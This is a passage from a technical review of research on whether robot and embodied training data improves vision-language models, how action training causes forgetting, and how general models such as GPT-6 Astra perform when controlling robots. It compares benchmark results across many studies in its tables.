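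About 70% of that rise came from five tests in which the model must mark a place in an image, such as where to put a cup. InternVL3 scored between 6% and 21% on them, and Vlaser between 41% and 70%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of similar size, scored between 31% and 68% without Vlaser's training, so much of the improvement may come from InternVL3 learning to give coordinates in the expected form. Three of the five tests also share their names with datasets in the training mixture. On MMSI-Bench, which tests spatial relations across several images, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 25.7% to 27.2%, and the 2-billion-parameter model's fell from 25.3% to 23.6%.

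Xiaomi's *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) combined robot and driving data. The team started from its own 7-billion-parameter general model, MiMo-VL. It first trained the model on general images and text together with robot and spatial questions, and then added questions about traffic scenes. It then trained the model on examples with written-out reasoning and finished with reinforcement learning.

MiMo-Embodied scored higher than MiMo-VL on all nine spatial tests, by 9.4 points on average. This is better evidence of wider benefits than Vlaser's average, because several of the tests have no counterpart in the training mixture. On CV-Bench, which asks about the position and depth of things in ordinary images, the score rose from 81.7% to 88.8%. It also rose from 72.3% to 77.2% on the relations test CRPE and from 59.3% to 78.7% on SAT.

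MiMo-VL is a poor control, though, because it also lacked the rest of the training mixture, including spatial questions based on 3D scans of rooms and a large set of web images that taught MiMo-Embodied to point at things. The version of MiMo-VL in the comparison had only supervised training, while MiMo-Embodied also had reinforcement learning, which could have raised its scores by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from the same year, scored 79.3% on SAT, slightly more than MiMo-Embodied.

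Comparing scores between papers doesn't help, because the same model can score very differently in each. On ERQA, a test of embodied reasoning, GPT-4o scores 32.5% in Xiaomi's table and 47.0% in that of Yang and colleagues. RoboBrain 2.0, a specialised robot model, scores 30.3% in one and 42.0% in the other. The two projects report improvements of 5.3 and 5.7 points for their own models, less than half of either difference.

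### What the robot recordings added

*Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the effects of the changes made to a model. Its model, RoboTracer, starts from the open VLM NVILA and learns to plan the path of a hand or an object through a scene. RoboTracer trained on 30 million questions and answers made from 466,000 web images, about 112,000 frames of scanned rooms and roughly 80,000 recordings of robot tasks, some of them simulated. It also trained on ordinary instruction data and has two new components that help it judge real-world size.

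They tested the version with 2 billion parameters on four general benchmarks of image understanding.

| General benchmark | NVILA-2B | RoboTracer-2B |
|---|---|---|
| MME (points) | 1547 | 1751 |
| MMBench | 78.63 | 77.62 |
| OK-VQA | 64.9 | 65.22 |
| POPE | 81.96 | 82.52 |

Apart from MME, the scores barely changed. Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to training on their spatial data together with general instruction data. NVILA received no comparable extra instruction data, so that data could explain the rise on MME. The table is better evidence that the model kept its general abilities than that robot data improved them.

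The gains were much larger on spatial questions. The 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 76.6% to 92.7% on the depth questions of BLINK, a general test of visual perception, and from 59.4% to 83.7% on RoboSpatial, a test designed for robotics.

Zhou and colleagues then retrained the smaller model, leaving out one source of data at a time, and tested it on Q-Spatial, a set of questions about real distances and sizes in photographs. The model trained on all the data answered 69.6% of the questions acceptably. That fell to 63.4% without the robot recordings, 51.5% without the web images, and 33.5% without the room scans.

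This comparison is the most informative one about transfer, because the test involves no robot and the models differ only in their data. Robot recordings seem to have added about six points. That is some 17 of the roughly 270 questions in Q-Spatial, so chance could explain much of the gain. Zhou and colleagues also didn't replace the missing recordings with other data, so the gain could partly reflect the difference in training set size. The room scans contributed about six times as much. One reason to expect robot data to help was that it records positions in metres, but here a scanner supplied most of that benefit without physical contact.

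*RoboVQA* (2023) collected 829,502 pairs of video and text in three office buildings, from robots, from people, and from people using a grasping tool. It found that models trained on all three sources answered questions better than models trained on the robot recordings alone, even when every test question was about a robot. It also found that, for a fixed budget, it was best to mix in the cheaper human recordings.

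### Simulated housework for language models

*Language Models Meet World Models* (Xiang, Tao and colleagues, 2023), an early direct test of the idea, tested whether experience in a simulated house would improve language models that had learned only from text. The experience came from VirtualHome, a simulator in which characters walk between rooms, pick things up and switch things on. The study used no robots or images.

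Xiang and colleagues gathered experience in two ways. In the first, a search program looked for a series of actions that reached a goal, such as having a fork and a plate on the table. It earned 2 points for each part of the goal it achieved and lost 0.1 for each step, which discouraged pointless actions. In the second, characters acted at random while the simulator logged where every object went. They turned this experience into four written exercises: planning a chore, naming a chore from its plan, counting the objects in a place, and listing the rooms an object had passed through.

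To keep the models from losing their other abilities, they added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the exercises + λ × Σ F_i × (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i* is the original value of a parameter, θ_i its new value, and F_i an estimate of how much that parameter matters for ordinary text. The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for changing a parameter grows with its importance, so training can change unimportant parameters freely. Training combined this penalty with a method that updates only a small set of added parameters.

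Across 18 tasks and several models, scores improved by 64% on average. This must be a relative figure, since planning scores, for example, rose only from 34 to 51. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, went from 30.4% to 67.0% on counting. On following an object through the house, it went from 33.9 to 98.7, while the ChatGPT of the time got 59.5. The models also did better on most of bAbI, an older set of reasoning puzzles. They became very slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. GPT-J's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, rose from 3.44 to 3.54.

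Xiang and colleagues also removed one exercise at a time, using the smallest model, GPT-Neo. This shows how narrow the benefit was.

| Skill | No training | All four exercises | Without the matching exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a chore | 21.3 | 49.7 | 14.5 |
| Naming a chore | 69.2 | 85.4 | 48.6 |
| Following an object | 30.8 | 85.9 | 29.9 |
| Counting objects | 22.7 | 28.9 | 35.1 |

In three cases the improvement disappeared, and the model ended up worse at planning and naming chores than before any training. Only counting improved without its own exercise. If training in a simulated house had taught the model something general about objects and rooms, the remaining three exercises should have preserved more of each skill.

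It is also doubtful that physical experience caused the improvement. The model received only sentences about who carried what where, with no forces or camera images. A short script that moves named objects between named rooms could write similar sentences without a simulator. The main comparisons are with untrained models and ChatGPT, so they can't separate the benefit of the simulator from that of practising this type of puzzle.

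### Gemini Robotics-ER and the frontier laboratories

A frontier laboratory could provide much stronger evidence by publishing its general model's scores with and without robot data. None of the studies above includes this comparison for a frontier laboratory's model. Their before-and-after results come from open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and robot data might help models of that size but not larger ones, or the reverse.

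Google's Gemini Robotics-ER, which specialises in embodied reasoning, is the obvious candidate for such a comparison. Anupam and colleagues tested version 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 on their sorting puzzles. The results below are for puzzles with three items at the highest reasoning setting.

| Puzzle (three items) | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in time order | 38.0% | 47.3% |
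| Objects by distance | 35.7% | 32.7% |
| Objects from left to right | 59.1% | 60.0% |

GPT-5 was clearly better than Gemini Robotics-ER at ordering frames and about equal on the other puzzles, even though the puzzles use images from robots' cameras, which should favour a model specialised for robotics. The gap in ordering was wider with five frames, where GPT-5 scored 18.7% and Gemini Robotics-ER 7.3%. When Anupam and colleagues drew boxes around the objects, Gemini Robotics-ER did better at sorting three objects from left to right, scoring 63.0% against GPT-5's 52.7%.

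This comparison can't show whether robot data helped or hurt performance, because the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. The relevant comparison would be with the general version of Gemini, which Anupam and colleagues didn't include. Both models are also more than a year old. Google's PaLM-E, trained on robot and web data together in 2023, was far larger than the open models, but it is mainly evidence about whether models keep their language abilities after that kind of training.

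### Whether better answers lead to better robots

If training on questions about robot scenes gives a model a better understanding of the physical world, that understanding should help when the model is later trained to control a robot. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by converting VLMs into VLAs with less than 1% new parameters, training them all on the same robot recordings with the same settings, and comparing their success in simulators.

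Before the conversion, they gave some of the models extra training on one of seven sets of embodied tasks, such as pointing, estimating distances and answering Robo2VLM's questions. The extra training did improve question answering. Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved by 60% on the Robo2VLM test set, about 20% on pointing and about 15% on a test of spatial understanding.

None of the extra training helped with control. On the simulated benchmark Calvin, where a robot has to complete up to five tasks in a row, the 3-billion-parameter model without extra training completed 3.86 on average. No model with extra training did better than its counterpart without it, and most did slightly worse, with more erratic results. The one that came closest to its baseline had been trained on a mixture of robot questions and general ones.

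The models may have only learned to answer a certain kind of question. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that answering questions and moving an arm require different visual information. When they froze the image-processing part of the 3-billion-parameter model during robot training, its average on Calvin dropped from 3.86 tasks to 2.86. Freezing the word embeddings made almost no difference.

They then trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict the movements in a set of real robot recordings, written as tokens, before converting it. When the later robot training left the image-processing part frozen, a model without this preparation succeeded in 27.6% of attempts, compared with 28.0% when only the language part had been prepared and 45.7% when the image-processing part had been prepared as well. Training on movements evidently taught the model to pick up information in images that its earlier training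 on images and text had missed. These scores all measure robot control, so they don't show whether that information also helps the model answer questions.

Two other results suggest that the type of question matters. In *MultihopSpatial* (2026), training Qwen3-VL-4B on questions that chain several spatial relations together improved its results on five outside spatial benchmarks. It also made the model a better starting point for robot control in the set-up of Zhang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues found that general embodied questions did little for Vlaser's control of robots, whereas questions about the robots and scenes it would later face made training faster and more successful. Their result supports matching the data closely to the task, which is a reason to doubt that robot data will help with tasks far from robots.

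### Near and far transfer

The table below sorts the main results into near and far transfer. Tests that repeat an exercise from training count as near, even if they show no robot scene. "Before" means the model without any of the extra training, except in the Q-Spatial row, where it means RoboTracer trained without the robot recordings.

| Transfer | Study | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
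| Near | Chen and colleagues | Whether the robot can reach an object | 29.3% | 80.2% |
| Near | Chen and colleagues | Whether the robot has finished its task | 47.7% | 68.0% |
| Near | Anupam and colleagues | Putting three robot images in order | 18.0% | 50.7% |
| Near | Yang and colleagues | Marking a described place (RefSpatial) | 5.6% | 59.2% |
| Near | *MiMo-Embodied* | Questions about robot tasks (RoboVQA) | 35.3% | 62.0% |
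| Near | Xiang and colleagues | Following an object through a house | 33.9 | 98.7 |
| Far | Anupam and colleagues | Space and movement (SAT) | 70.7% | 68.7–70.7% |
| Far | *MiMo-Embodied* | Space and movement (SAT) | 59.3% | 78.7% |
| Far | *MiMo-Embodied* | Relations between objects (CRPE) | 72.3% | 77.2% |
| Far | Yang and colleagues | Relations across images (MMSI-Bench) | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| Far | Zhou and colleagues | Distances in photographs (Q-Spatial) | 63.4% | 69.6% |
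| Far | Zhou and colleagues | General image questions (MMBench) | 78.6% | 77.6% |
| Far | Xiang and colleagues | Predicting ordinary text (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.44 | 3.54 |

Anupam and colleagues trained on robot images alone and saw no gain on SAT. Xiaomi's team trained on robot data, room scans, web images and traffic scenes, added reinforcement learning, and gained 19 points. Its model started from a lower score and so had more room to improve, but the difference most likely comes from the parts of its training other than the robot data.

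## What training on robot actions does to language and vision abilities

Google built PaLM-E in 2023 by attaching an image encoder to the language model PaLM and training the combination on robot and web data together. The developers tested each version and the PaLM model it was built from on 21 language benchmarks. On the tasks that required writing text, the version with 12 billion parameters had lost 87.3% of its original model's performance, and the version with 562 billion had lost 3.9%.

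The PaLM-E results suggested that making models larger would solve catastrophic forgetting, but they came from a mild test of what robot data does. Only about 9% of the training mixture came from robots, and the model wrote instructions for a separate controller instead of producing movements. VLAs produce movements themselves, and most of their training data usually comes from robots. Researchers have since found that a small model trained this way can lose its language ability completely, but that fairly simple measures prevent most of the loss. They have found much less evidence that learning to produce movements improves a model's language or vision.

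### How a new task overwrites an old one

A neural network stores all its abilities in the same weights. After each batch of examples, the training program calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and shifts every weight slightly that way. The gradient reflects only the current batch, so if the batch contains only robot movements, damage to the model's grammar does not increase the error.

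Two weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose a language task works best when weight a equals 3, and an action task works best when a and b add up to 1:

language error = (a − 3)²

action error = (a + b − 1)²

After training on language, weight a is 3 and weight b is 0, so the language error is 0 and the action error is 4. Training on the action task alone then lowers both weights by the same amount, until a is 2 and b is −1. This reduces the action error to 0 but raises the language error to 1. Both errors would be 0 with a at 3 and b at −2, but action training doesn't favor that solution because it only reduces the action error.

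If some language examples stay in the training mixture, they pull a back towards 3, and b makes up the difference. This is why a small share of general data can prevent much of the forgetting. Larger models forget less, and the example suggests this is because they have more weights that can change without affecting language.

Robot data makes the problem worse because it is so uniform. Du, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMidtrain*, ran robot recordings and ordinary image-text examples through a vision-language model and measured how widely the resulting vectors spread. The robot data scored 1.26 and the general image-text data 1.96, on a scale where a set of identical examples would score 1. The robot recordings formed tight clusters, mostly far from the other data.

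### Toyota's measurements of forgetting

The Toyota study by Lin and colleagues, which found that written descriptions of human videos help robots with unfamiliar tasks, also contains the most detailed measurements of forgetting. The researchers took PaliGemma2, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters, and added a new action module that outputs continuous movements. The VLM processes the camera images and the instruction, then passes a compact summary to the module.

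The researchers had about 4,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects. The two-armed robot they wanted to control supplied 523 hours, 12 other robot set-ups supplied 1,150, and the rest was human video. They also had 50 million image-text samples, including questions about spatial relations and where to point in a picture, and descriptions of the robot and human recordings, many of them written by GPT-5. Their 89 models differed mainly in which data they received and when. A round of training normally lasted 200,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 26 million examples.

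Lin and colleagues extracted the VLMs from some of the trained models and gave them general tests to see how their language and vision abilities had changed. The table's middle columns add one kind of data at a time, from left to right.

| Test | PaliGemma2 at the start | Robot actions only | + image-text questions | + descriptions of robot recordings | + descriptions of human video | + other robots' actions | PaliGemma2 tuned to follow instructions |
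|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA | 24% | 2% | 39% | 49% | 48% | 47% | 55% |
| GQA | 32% | 0% | 58% | 58% | 56% | 58% | 60% |
| SpatialEval | 26% | 2% | 28% | 32% | 39% | 33% | 34% |
| MMBench | 1% | 0% | 26% | 60% | 33% | 56% | 68% |
| SEED-Bench | 24% | 3% | 49% | 65% | 51% | 63% | 70% |
| LEGO | 3% | 1% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| MME, perception (points) | 702 | 194 | 88 | 978 | 1,397 | 1,320 | 1,449 |
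| MME, reasoning (points) | 243 | 44 | 55 | 177 | 254 | 268 | 299 |

After training on robot actions alone, the model could no longer generate language. Its error signal came only from movements, so none of the 26 million examples rewarded it for producing words.

Adding image-text questions to the training mostly reversed this. The model that received them, first by themselves and then as a tenth of each batch of robot data, ended above its starting point on six of the eight scores, but both MME scores stayed far below where they had started. Lin and colleagues kept the share of these questions small and gave the error on text a weight of only 0.02, because larger shares or weights made the robots worse at familiar tasks.

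No other single kind of data lifted the model above its starting point. With recordings from other robots, it got 1% or less on every test scored in percent. With descriptions of human video, its best score on those tests was 9%. The order of training weakens this evidence. Lin and colleagues got their best robots by training first on several kinds of data, including recordings from other robots, and then on the target robot's movements alone. By the end, a model trained in that order would have forgotten any language it learned in the first round.

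### Where the gains of the full mixture came from

The model trained on everything beat the original PaliGemma2 on all eight scores, but several details of the experiment mean we can't conclude from this that a general model can benefit from robot data.

The original PaliGemma2 is a poor baseline because it had finished general pretraining but had not yet learned to follow instructions. It scored 24% on SEED-Bench, about what guessing among four options gives, so much of the improvement could come from learning how to answer questions. The version in the last column was tuned to answer questions without any robot data, and it equals or beats the full mixture on every score.

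The steps in the table also show little benefit from robot actions. When Lin and colleagues added the other robots' recordings in the last step, four scores rose, three fell and one stayed the same. The score on SpatialEval fell from 39% to 33%, although it tests spatial reasoning, where one would most expect robot data to help.

Even the four increases may not be due to the robot recordings. Adding the recordings required an extra round of training, and a fifth of each batch in that round consisted of image-text questions and descriptions of human video. At 256 examples a batch and 200,000 steps, the round added about ten million examples with text.

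The scores also vary too much to support fine distinctions. As training data was added, the MMBench score rose from 26% to 60%, fell to 33%, then rose again to 56%. The fall came when descriptions of people's hands were added. This data more likely changed how the model answers, in a way the test marks as wrong, than erased half of its general knowledge.

The most encouraging result for robot data is the rise in the MMBench score from 26% to 60% when descriptions of robot recordings were added to the training data. Five other scores rose at the same step. But the model was learning to predict text here, much of it written by GPT-5 about pictures, and Lin and colleagues didn't test whether the same number of descriptions of ordinary photographs would have raised the scores as much.

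### Stopping the error signal from the action module

Physical Intelligence's π0 has the same basic layout as Toyota's models, with a pretrained VLM and a new action module called the action expert. The action expert starts from random weights, so its errors are large at first. In ordinary training, these errors flow back into the VLM and change it too. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, suspect that this interference is why such models follow instructions badly. In one of their examples, π0 was supposed to put a spoon into a bin but grasped a piece of trash instead.

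The simplest way to protect a VLM's language abilities is to freeze it and train only the action expert. This preserves those abilities perfectly, but the robots succeeded in 0% of attempts. A VLM trained on web data evidently doesn't extract the information a robot needs from an image. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar but milder effect when they froze only the image-processing part of their models.

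Driess and colleagues propose a compromise that they call knowledge insulation:

- The VLM learns to predict the robot's movements as action tokens.
- It also keeps training on general image-text data and on written descriptions of what the robot should do next.
- The action expert learns to turn the VLM's internal activations into continuous movements, but the training program stops its error signal before it reaches the VLM.

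The total error is

error on words and action tokens + α × error on continuous movements

where α sets the balance, and the error on continuous movements changes only the action expert. In the example with two weights, this amounts to letting the action error move b but not a. When the robot is running, it uses only the action expert, which is much faster than writing out tokens. An earlier model that wrote its movements as tokens needed about 750 milliseconds to compute one second of movement.

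Stopping a signal can only prevent damage, because the VLM can't learn from a signal it never receives. Under this method, anything the VLM learns from robot data comes from the action tokens. Driess and colleagues evaluate the method on robot tasks, where it speeds up training and improves instruction following, so their results provide no evidence of a gain in general question answering.

Lin and colleagues tested similar action tokens and found them less useful. They used FAST, the same scheme as Driess and colleagues, which compressed each short burst of movement into about 42 tokens. Training the VLM to predict these tokens didn't improve the robots' performance overall and made them worse at unfamiliar tasks. Lin and colleagues think that tokens which encode a movement almost exactly push the VLM towards precise copying and away from more widely useful features. Results did improve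 when they added tokens from other robots, so they leave open that the method could help with much more data. The two teams used different architectures and data, and either could explain the disagreement.

### Keeping general data in the mixture

*Qwen-VLA*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, combines a 4-billion-parameter VLM with a 1.15-billion-parameter action module. The team uses the action module's errors to update the VLM, but protects the VLM by training the module beforehand. At first the VLM is frozen, and the module learns to produce movements from written instructions alone, with no images. When the VLM unfreezes, the module's errors are less disruptive because its weights are no longer random.

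The other protection is the training mixture, which is 74.2% robot trajectories and 3.4% general image-text data, including captions, questions that need world knowledge, and reading text in images. Data that trains the model to write text makes up 8.5% of the mixture. This covers the general data, questions about locating objects, questions about driving, and detailed descriptions of robot actions. PaLM-E's mixture was close to the reverse, with about 9% from robots.

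Keeping image-text data in the training mixture made the robots better at complicated tasks. Success rose from 51.1% to 56.0% on a set of simulated kitchen tasks and from 81.8% to 86.4% on a benchmark of two-armed tasks. On two simpler benchmarks, the data made almost no difference.

The Qwen team lists as a limitation that training on actions "can modestly regress some pure vision-language and navigation evaluations", but gives no general vision-language scores. Mixing in 3.4% general data therefore limits forgetting without quite preventing it. There is no sign of a gain, even though the mixture includes more than 10,000 hours of public robot recordings and over 1,000 hours of the team's own, several times what Lin and colleagues had.

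### Choosing data that resembles robot data

Du and colleagues try to bring the VLM closer to what a robot needs before action training begins, using only images with text.

They started with a large pool of image-text examples, from web pictures with captions to the questions that Robo2VLM makes from robot recordings. They then trained a simple classifier to tell robot data from the examples in the pool. The best possible classifier gives an example x the score

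s(x) = p_robot(x) ÷ (p_robot(x) + p_pool(x))

where p_robot and p_pool are how likely such an example is among robot data and in the pool. An example that is three times as likely among robot data scores 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. The classifier usually reached 90% accuracy within 100 training steps, which shows how little the two kinds of data resemble each other. Questions that required locating things in space tended to score high, while a question about the text on a book cover scored low. Du and colleagues kept the 1.28 million highest-scoring examples and trained the VLM on them before it learned any movements.

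With a 1.1-billion-parameter VLM, the average number of tasks the robot completed in a row on the Calvin benchmark rose from 3.17 to 3.71, and success on five real-world tasks rose from 54% to 72% over 50 attempts. Part of the gain came from extra training of any kind. When Du and colleagues picked examples at random from the same pool, the Calvin score still rose to 3.40, about two-fifths of the full gain.

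They also tested the VLM on general benchmarks before and after this step.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object in the picture?) | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| BLINK (visual perception) | 43.5 | 40.5 |
| VisuLogic (visual puzzles) | 21.0 | 24.9 |
| 3DSRBench (spatial relations in three dimensions) | 47.9 | 49.5 |
| SpatialEval (spatial reasoning) | 49.8 | 48.0 |

Two scores rose, two fell and one barely moved, and the average went from 49.7 to 49.8. The selected data brought no overall gain or loss, although the selection favoured spatial questions and three of the five tests involve them. These scores were measured before the VLM learned any movements. Du and colleagues then trained all its weights on robot actions without image-text data, the same treatment that wiped out language abilities in the Toyota experiment. Their method gives robot training a better starting point but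 does nothing to preserve language abilities afterwards.

### Physical data from the start of pretraining

*DM0* (2026), from Dexmal and StepFun, argues that a VLM trained on the web and adapted to robots later lacks physical grounding and forgets its general skills as it learns motor skills. It instead proposes including robot data from the start of training, alongside web pages, exam questions, scanned documents and driving scenes.

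They began with an existing language model of 1.7 billion parameters, added an image encoder, and trained the combination on 1.2 trillion tokens of this mixture. The model therefore sees physical data from the start of its visual training, but its language comes from ordinary text. The form of the data matters even more than the timing, because the robot recordings appear at this stage as questions and captions, such as where an object is in the robot's camera image or how two objects are positioned relative to each other. The model learns no movements until the next stage, which uses 200 million samples and mixes robot trajectories with image-text data.

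In that stage, *DM0* borrows from knowledge insulation. On robot data, the VLM learns to predict action tokens, but the action module's errors don't update it. On other data, the VLM trains normally. The model therefore starts training on motor commands about as late as competing models do, with the same protection against their effects on the VLM.

In its main results, on a benchmark of 30 real robot tasks, versions specialised for the tasks succeeded 62.0% of the time on average, more than ten points ahead of the previous best, and a single model for all tasks succeeded 37.3% of the time. These results don't separate the effect of the early physical data from that of the rest of the training. Doing so would require an otherwise identical model pretrained on 1.2 trillion tokens without the robot and driving examples.

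### Poor methods or poor lessons

None of these methods has produced clear evidence that training on robot actions makes a model better at language or at understanding images. This may be because current methods fail to use much of what a model could learn from actions, or because a language model has little to learn from them.

The methods can reasonably be blamed, since their designers wanted good robots and tried to protect the VLM's general skills. Knowledge insulation keeps the continuous record of movement, which is the most exact one, away from the VLM altogether. Without such protection, a model that has lost its language will score zero on a written question about which of two boxes is heavier, even if it has learned to push them correctly. The zeros in the Toyota experiment therefore measure lost language, and we can't tell from them whether the model learned anything about the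 physical world.

Zhang and colleagues found that the image-processing part of a VLM learned something new from movements. This finding also suggests the same conclusion, though they measured the benefit only on robot tasks.

The evidence that the training data causes the loss of language ability comes from experiments in which models kept that ability. When Lin and colleagues added 1,150 hours of other robots' actions to a data mixture that already protected language, some scores rose and others fell. The Qwen team trained on about ten times as much and reported slight losses. In the Toyota study, language and image data mostly helped robot performance rather than the reverse. Image-text questions and written descriptions of recordings improved the robots more than other robots' actions did.

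Robot trajectories include numbers that web video lacks, such as joint angles, commands and forces. *Qwen-VLA* reports that giving the model joint angles as well as camera images raised its success rate on a benchmark for two-armed robots by at most 0.7 points on the easy version and 1.3 on the hard one, from 88.7% and 87.4%. The Qwen team thinks the cameras already show where the arm is. Since joint angles help so little with moving the arm, they seem unlikely to help much with conversation. Commands and forces might help more, but the experiment didn't test them.

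For language, the robot data seems to be the larger part of the problem. No one has proposed a mechanism by which predicting wrist rotations would improve writing or arithmetic, and the scores don't suggest one. The evidence on spatial perception is weaker. The drop in SpatialEval score from 39% to 33% comes from one sequence of training runs whose other scores swing by 20 points or more, and it coincided with a change in the training schedule.

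The VLMs in these experiments are also small, at roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. If PaLM-E's figures hold for training on robot movements, a model a hundred times larger would forget little even without special protection. Any gain from the robot data would then be much easier to see in its test scores, because forgetting would hardly offset it.

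## How well general models control robots without specialised robot training

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as a general model in September 2026, and within days people were connecting it to robots. In one widely shared video, an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm, paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and it painted a good likeness after a few attempts. Earlier general models mostly gave a robot high-level instructions and left the movements to a trained robot model, but Astra specified the gripper's positions itself (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

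If a general model can already act in the physical world, robot data may not be necessary for physical understanding. How strong this argument is depends on how well these models control robots and whether their training included any robot data.

In July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, had several language models control a range of simulated robots and a real robot dog, using commands ranging from high-level instructions down to individual motors. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a standard set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, the models completed between 0 and 5.5%. Two months later, the same kind of test gave a very different result.

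### How a language model moves an arm

In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, Astra receives images from three cameras, the positions of the robot's two hands, its joint angles and a written record of what has happened so far. It outputs a target position and rotation for a gripper and how far the gripper should open. The robot moves, and Astra receives new images along with the distance between the target position and the position the hand reached. It then outputs the next target, up to 100 times per attempt. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) calls this direct robot control. The model writes its commands as structured text, the same way it answers questions, whereas a VLA usually needs an added action module.

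Ordinary robot software does the rest. It rejects impossible targets, plans a path, and works out how far each joint must turn to bring the hand to the target, a calculation known as inverse kinematics. Suppose an arm has two segments of 30 centimetres each and the target is 30 centimetres from the shoulder. Then

cos(elbow angle) = (30² + 30² − 30²) ÷ (2 × 30 × 30) = 0.5

and the elbow must bend to 60 degrees. Real arms have more joints, but the step is still geometry, and it includes no knowledge of mugs or friction. Zhang and colleagues also withheld depth readings and ready-made motions such as "pick" and "place". Two other language models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, used the same software and succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts, so the software can't be what made Astra good.

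A model can also write a program that controls the robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared three approaches on a two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells training data. Astra first wrote a conventional program, which located objects with a separately trained image model, built a 3D scene and planned the movements. The robot had to pick a named object from three and put it in the right one of two containers. The program succeeded in 30% of 20 scenes, while Astra succeeded in 90% when it chose the movements itself from the images. The program failed on almost every object with an unusual shape, such as a clamp, because a program has to anticipate each case. When Astra instead picked from a list of preset motions, its success rate was only 25% on an easier test.

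General models control robots better when they can check the result of each movement. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a simulated test in which researchers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target. Success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average attempt grew from 33 minutes to 58. When they removed the record of earlier steps, the model solved two of four block-placing puzzles instead of all four. In the two failures, it picked up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful placement.

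General models seem to rely mainly on judging where things are when they control robots. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested one general model by interfering with different parts of the process, and found that success depended more on estimating the right target in space than on working out joint movements. The same system completed 15 of 20 attempts at four real tasks without any practice.

### Against 40 trained robot models

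The most direct comparison comes from RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots with a public ranking of 40 trained robot models. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each of its 42 tasks. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of the 2,100 attempts, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best of the trained models. The table gives the success rates for each group of tasks, with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 for comparison.

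| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Open-ended tasks | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 4.6% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 5.5% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 6.9% |

Astra's lead came from tasks where the hard part is understanding what to do. It arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, and no trained model did so in more than 5%. On one task based on the tile game mahjong, Astra never succeeded, while the best trained model succeeded 90% of the time. A recording shows Astra choosing the correct tile, so it understood the task in at least that attempt. Astra also failed every time at inserting tubes into a rack, where DM0.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts.

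The comparison slightly favoured Astra because it received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained models did not have. Zhang and colleagues caution that Astra might have failed because it lacked physical knowledge, because it misjudged distances in the images, or because the interface was too crude for fine work.

Other benchmarks show a similar division. In Astranomy, an Nvidia study, Astra succeeded in 66.3% of attempts when it produced movements directly and 74.8% when it worked through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which gave it tools and a continuous memory (未尽研究, *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI*, 2026). Specialised robot models scored 51.0% on the same ranking (O'Shei, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, 2026). In the RoboColiseum simulation, four general models beat the specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space,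 but all four did worse than a specialised model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

Many researchers therefore combine the two. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which a general model directs the task and hands over to a trained robot model for physical contact. How the task is divided between the models makes a large difference. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026), a report on Astra's effect on the robotics industry, gives results from tests by the Chinese company SenseTime and its partners. A system in which Astra only set intermediate goals for a VLA succeeded 5.8% of the time. The rate rose to 25.8% when Astra instead reviewed four movements proposed by the VLA before the robot made any of them.

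### Tests on real arms

Simulators don't reproduce some faults of real hardware, such as an arm that sags under its own weight. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), nine general models controlled a real two-armed robot on six RoboDojo tasks, including stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects into a safe. Each model had 20 attempts per task and 40 actions per attempt, and earned partial credit for the stages it completed.

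The best models had average scores of 45 to 48%, mostly from partial credit, and complete successes were fairly rare. GPT-6 Astra graded the attempts from video, including its own, which is a weakness in the design. Leet and colleagues found that models seldom got stuck. The weaker ones used up their 40 actions, often by closing the gripper on nothing, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 64% of its grasps. The stronger ones usually failed because of an accident they couldn't undo. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 squeezed a pen cap on its curved side and shot it out of reach.

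The bowls were too wide for the gripper, so a model had to pinch the thin wall of a bowl, which gave the same gripper reading as closing on air. The stronger models tested their grip by trying to lift the bowl. The weaker ones often misread the number and let go of bowls they were already holding. Five of the nine models completed this task in at least 70% of attempts, and the other four in at most 25%. Lifting a bowl to check the grip is a small example of learning by intervention, the ability that advocates of physical interaction consider hardest to get from the web. The stronger models did this without any training by the testers.

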